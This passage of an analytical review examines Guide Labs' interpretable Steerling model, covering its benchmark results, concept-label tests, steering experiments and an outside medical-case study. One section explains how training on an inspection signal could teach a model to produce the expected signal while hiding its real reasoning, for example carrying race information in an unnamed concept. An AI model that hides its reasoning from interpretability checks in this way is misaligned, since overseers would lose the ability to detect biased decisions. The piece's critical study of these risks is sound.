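Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek depends on GSM8K, one of the benchmarks that mid-training improved most. Without it, Steerling averages 52.9, below LLaMA 2 (54.0) and DeepSeek (54.6). The comparison also omits the two programming tests, on which Steerling did badly.

The company's own figures contradict its further claim that Steerling is ahead of the models trained at comparable budgets. LLaDA scores ten points higher than Steerling and used about twice its compute, as did the two models that Steerling beats. LLaDA is also the most similar model in the table, since both are masked diffusion models of the same size. But the two had different training data, and data can matter more than compute. OLMo 2, for example, beats LLaMA 3 with about a quarter of the compute. The table therefore can't show how much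 of Steerling's deficit comes from interpretability and how much from the data or the faulty masking.

The gap is wider for the instruction-tuned version. It averages 33.6, 26% below the 45.4 average for its five peers, and beats only LLaMA 2.

In an outside comparison, *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Steerling and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary model of similar size, could spot the dangerous cases among 400 patient cases. Steerling flagged 35% of the dangerous cases and about 31% of the harmless ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. Qwen flagged 45% and 16%, respectively. This is a poor result for Steerling, but Qwen had been tuned to follow instructions, and Guide Labs had released only Steerling's base model at the time. A base model can fail a task like this because it doesn't answer the question properly.

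Five of the six models in the company's table date from 2023 and 2024, and the sixth, LLaDA, from 2025. Small open models have improved since then, partly because they are trained on much more text. Ai2 trained its 2.7-billion-parameter Olmicro on 5.27 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Guide Labs used for Steerling. Olmicro is much smaller than Steerling, so training it took a similar amount of compute. *K2-Horizon* (Xing, 2026) describes six open models, four of which share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens. According to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026), the family includes a seven-billion-parameter model for laptops and phones that can take in about 512,000 tokens at once, while Guide Labs trained Steerling on sequences of 4,096.

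Newer rankings also use different tests. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, scored MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B, a small open-weight model from China, at 11 on its Intelligence Index and a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta at 6. Scores on this index and on Ai2's benchmark suite can't be compared with Steerling's average of 51.6, so the exact gap between Steerling and current models is unknown.

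### The missing control

The best way to measure any loss in performance from the concept module would be to train a second eight-billion-parameter model on the same data, with the same masking, but without the module. Madsen and colleagues report no such model in the main text or the appendices. The appendices describe experiments that change one setting at a time, but these use models of about 1.5 billion parameters, all of which include the module.

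A full control would take roughly another 161,000 processor-hours, which is a lot for a small startup, but a smaller test would still be useful. Guide Labs could train one pair of models, with and without the module, at ten times the largest compute budget in its scaling experiment. Each model would need about 4% of the compute used for Steerling, and comparing them would show whether the gap stays constant beyond the range the company has tested.

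## Do the concepts explain and control what the model writes?

An explanation made of named concepts is useful only if the names are right, so Guide Labs tested the names on people. The test used lists of words that appear unusually often in the passages Atlas labels with a given concept. In the first phase, nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They wrote their own names and rated how clearly the words pointed to a single idea. Madsen and colleagues report that, across 303 responses, people recognised a concept 55% of the time, judged the words borderline 27% of the time and found them incoherent 17% of the time.

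In the second phase, eight people rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98, and the names people had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from other concepts averaged 2.72 when the two concepts had similar meanings and 2.08 when the concepts only came from neighbouring subjects.

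This is good evidence that Mistral wrote sensible names, although 34 concepts are only about 0.1% of the library. But the test did not involve Steerling. The word lists come from labelled text, so a name can fit its list perfectly even if the variable with that name inside Steerling represents something else.

### Measuring the concepts inside the model

Madsen and colleagues use four measures for the model itself.

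| Measure | Better when | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (errors in detecting labelled concepts) | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (overlap of known and unknown concepts) | lower | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (share of the logit from concepts) | higher | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (from 1 to 5) | higher | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The alignment score comes closest to testing whether the concepts' names are accurate. For a sample of concepts, the team takes the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and has a language model rate how well they match the concept's name and description. Steerling scores fairly well. Mid-training included a loss that rewarded this match, but the score was already 3.73 beforehand, so the model had mostly learned the match without being trained on it directly. However, the score only measures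 how a concept affects the output once it is active, so a concept called "Appellate procedure" could favour the right words and still activate in response to something other than appellate procedure.

On its own, Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is almost no evidence that the model detects concepts well, although the loss is meant to measure this. Any passage contains very few of the 33,732 concepts, so a model can get a low loss by treating every concept as very unlikely. In its own test, the annotator predicted about eight concepts per passage. At that rate, by a rough calculation, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

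The formula behind the 88% contribution figure ignores whether each contribution is positive or negative, so the figure does not mean that concepts explain 88% of each prediction. Suppose the known concepts add 5 to a token's logit, the unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1. The concepts cancel out, and the final logit of 1 equals the residual. The formula still gives the concepts a contribution of 10/11, or 0.91.

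Training could produce this kind of cancellation. It fits the unknown concepts to whatever the labelled concepts leave out of the hidden state, so if a labelled concept pushes a logit too far one way, training adjusts the unknown concepts to push it back. The independence loss discourages this, because concepts that cancel each other are correlated. But the overlap it measures nearly doubled during instruction tuning, while the contribution rose slightly. The higher contribution in the version behind Clarity may therefore not be an improvement. A better test would be to delete the residual from the finished model and measure how much worse its predictions get.

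The figure also counts the roughly 100,000 unknown concepts, which had no names during training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) shows that many of them make sense. One favours British spellings, another groups words for "you" in six languages, and a third responds to broken Unicode (garbled characters). On a coherence score computed from the model's representations, most unknown concepts fall around 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones. A language model given the top tokens and labels for both groups rated them about equally crisp and useful.

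So the unknown concepts aren't just filler. But the company names them through post-hoc interpretation, working out what each direction in the finished model seems to mean. The architecture makes this easier because anyone can calculate exactly which tokens a direction makes more likely, though a plausible name may still leave something out.

### Do the measures improve with scale?

Guide Labs claims that larger models become easier to understand. Madsen and colleagues applied the four measures to the models from their scaling experiment, and scores on all four improved with compute for both left-to-right and diffusion models. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the effects of model size and data. Larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating known from unknown concepts, while more training text mainly improved alignment.

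The trends are real, but compute alone explained only 49% to 75% of the variation between models, depending on the measure. Treating model size and the amount of training text as separate factors raised this to between 62% and 94%.

A closer fit to the small models did not always mean a better forecast for Steerling. The compute-only formula predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the actual figure was 1.55, which Guide Labs presents as better than predicted. The formula with separate terms for size and text explained 94% of the variation in this measure among the small diffusion models, but it predicted 0.62 for Steerling, so by that standard Steerling did much worse than expected. The alignment forecasts, 3.87 and 3.97, were much closer to the actual figure of 3.77.

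The fixed library is a problem here too, because a very small network has little room for 33,732 concepts. Some of the improvement probably comes from giving the same library more space. Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts, and if the library grows along with the model, the measures may improve more slowly or not at all.

### What an explanation can leave out

More fundamentally, the LessWrong post on Steerling calls the concept loss an obvious example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signal that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way can learn to produce the expected signal while computing its answer another way, in which case inspecting the signal reveals little. The author asked interpretability researchers for their views, but no reply appears under the post.

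The comparison is only partly fair. The technique is most dangerous when trainers penalise a model for what its internal signals reveal, because hiding that information then lowers the penalty. Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for recognising what a passage is about, which creates no obvious incentive to hide anything. But the loss doesn't measure whether the model uses a concept, so the author is right that agreement with the labels doesn't establish an effect on the output.

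Madsen and colleagues suggest that later training could reward a model for which concepts it uses to make decisions. The objection would be much stronger against this kind of training, which the company may try next. If the trainers penalised a concept for an applicant's race, the model could keep that concept inactive and carry the same information in an unnamed one. The explanation would then not mention race, even though the decision was still biased.

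Even without any such pressure, the concepts explain only the last step. If the model is about to write that a bank should refuse a loan, the hidden state already favours the word "refuse", and the module can only describe that state. Reasons are even harder to find because most of the library's concepts describe what a text is about. The explanation for "refuse" might well be "Loan rejection" and "Formal tone", which is accurate but doesn't show why the model turned the applicant down.

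Madsen and colleagues accept part of this, since they promise only certain specified explanations. The concepts, combined with input attribution, might show that an applicant's surname affected the answer, but they would not show the steps between the surname and the refusal.

Their answer on leakage is less satisfying, because they describe training methods that should reduce it, but none of their four measures tests for it. One test would be to try to predict a person's gender from the activation of concepts unrelated to gender.

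An appendix by Basu and colleagues contains a hint of the problem. They ran 200 medical cases through Steerling with the patient described as white, Black or Hispanic, and hundreds of concepts had significantly different activations depending on the patient's race. Some of these must be concepts about race, whose activations should change. But the library has only 38 labels specifically for demographic references, so the labels of the other affected concepts would be worth checking.

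### Steering towards a topic

If changing a concept, or "steering" it, changes the text in the way its name suggests, that is evidence that the concept has an effect and its name is at least roughly right. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 random concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave each text one score from 0 to 2 for how strongly the concept came through and another for quality. The team combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. For comparison, they put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering.

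| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly puts the topic into the text. It did so more strongly than prompting, but the writing was much worse, and prompting had the better combined score. Mid-training raised steering's combined score to 1.148, almost equal to prompting's earlier score. Madsen and colleagues don't give a new score for prompting, which probably improved too, since mid-training made the model better at nearly everything. They also don't say how many of the concepts that had never responded to steering began to respond.

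The combined score slightly overstates performance because it averages concept and quality scores over all the texts before combining them. When the team instead calculated a harmonic mean for each text and then averaged those, steering after mid-training scored 0.963. Some texts must have been strong on the concept but poor in quality, or the reverse.

The steering practice seems to have helped. In a shorter mid-training run of 10 billion tokens, the combined score was 1.088 without the practice and 1.189 with it. Most of the gain came from better writing.

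Nguyen (2026) had reported a larger test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* two days after the model's release, using 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371, for a combined score of 0.997. Nguyen concludes that both scores "remain high", but 0.783 is well under half the maximum if the scale is the same as in the technical report. Nguyen also calls prompting unreliable but did not include it in the test.

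Madsen and colleagues are wrong to claim that this kind of control "is not possible in other existing models". A few lines later, they call adding directions to a model's hidden states a well-established technique. Steerling differs in providing a ready-made direction for every concept in a large named library, so users don't have to derive one from examples. This is convenient, but to show that the built-in directions also work better, the company would have to compare them with directions extracted from an ordinary model.

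### Steering away from harmful answers

At the release, Guide Labs promised that concept control could replace "thousands of safety training examples". In March, it offered evidence from a test on prompts about subjects such as weapons and self-harm. The base model gave harmful answers to 80% of them. Concept control cut this to 29%, which the company says was a better result than an ordinary LLaMA-8B model achieved after fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples.

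The company used two methods. One suppresses the concepts that are active during a harmful answer. The other records the concept activations behind the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes them on the model when it receives a harmful prompt. The second method could work even if every concept had the wrong name, because activations that produced a sentence once are likely to produce it again.

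Guide Labs reports no results for harmless prompts, which matter just as much because a system that refused everything would reduce harmful answers to zero. Someone also has to decide which prompts should trigger the refusal, and safety training largely teaches a model to make that decision. The fall to 29% shows that the activations can change the output a great deal, but not that concept control can replace safety training. The company says that the method has limits and that it has only begun stress-testing.

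### An outside test on medical cases

In March 2026, Basu and colleagues, researchers outside the company, published a harder test of whether steering could correct a model's mistakes. The test used 400 cases. One doctor wrote 200 of them, and a panel of three doctors judged 132 of these to be dangerous. The other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and 12 of those were dangerous.

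The researchers tried to correct Steerling on the doctor-written cases, where it had caught 47 dangers and missed 85. For each case, they used the other cases to find the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between caught and missed dangers. They held those concepts at various levels while the model wrote its answer, and did the same with random concepts for comparison.

| Change to 20 concepts | Missed dangers corrected | Correct detections spoiled |
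|---|---|---|
| Danger-related concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Danger-related concepts set to a high level from successful cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Steering made the model worse overall. After the first change it detected 39 of the 132 dangers, down from 47, and the difference between steering danger-related concepts and random ones was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that steering disturbed the model's writing in general and did not correct its judgement. They suggest that the concepts contribute very little to the model's internal state, since 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01.

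That last inference is weak because most texts have nothing to do with most of the 33,732 concepts, so nearly all of them should be close to zero. The remaining 0.08% comes to about 27 concepts per case, roughly what one would expect from a model that uses at most 32 known concepts at each position.

The result for the random concepts suggests a bigger problem with the experiment. Setting 20 random concepts to zero should have changed almost nothing, because nearly all were practically at zero already, but 29 of the 47 correct answers became wrong. The most likely reason is chance. Basu and colleagues seem to have let the model choose its words partly at random, so a tiny difference early on could lead to a different answer. They don't report rerunning the model with the concepts left alone, which would have shown how often its answers change anyway. With this much noise, the test could easily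 miss a modest benefit from steering.

The scoring is also noisy. The software counted a danger as detected if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". A broader list of phrases raised Steerling's detection rate from 35% to 43%, and that of Qwen, the ordinary model in the study, from 45% to 73%. The model's instructions also included "call 911" as an example of an action. Steerling was a base model at the time, and a base model may repeat part of its instructions, which the software would count as a correct detection.

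The intervention was also weaker than the one Guide Labs recommends. Basu and colleagues set the activations between 0 and 1, while Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the documentation for the public software, suggests 2 to amplify a concept and −1 to suppress it. The technical report uses a stronger method that adds the concept's direction in many layers. The choice of concepts may have mattered even more. The selected concepts had an average activation of 0.053 when the model caught a danger and 0.051 when it missed one, so they had little to do with whether it succeeded. A doctor using Steerling as intended would pick concepts by name. The researchers also describe the library as medical, although only about 8% of its concepts are medical.

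Because of these faults, the study is poor evidence that concept steering can't work, but it doesn't show that steering works either. Guide Labs had advertised direct edits to concept activations in February, and this was a reasonable attempt to use them on a real problem. Steering also worked better on an ordinary model, Qwen, in the same study. Basu and colleagues extracted a direction from Qwen after training, and adding it at high strength corrected 19 of 79 missed dangers and spoiled only 4 of 65 correct detections. That result is probably somewhat inflated, because they appear to have derived the direction from the same cases they tested it on.

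The company's steering tests measure whether a text is about the chosen topic, but doctors and lenders need to know whether steering leads to better decisions. A model can write much more about emergencies without getting any better at recognising one. Guide Labs could repeat the medical test with its instruction-tuned model and its stronger steering method, since the doctor-written cases and the code are public. But the technical report doesn't cite the medical study, and none of the posts on Guide Labs' blog up to the end of October 2026 appears to be a reply to the study or to the LessWrong objection.
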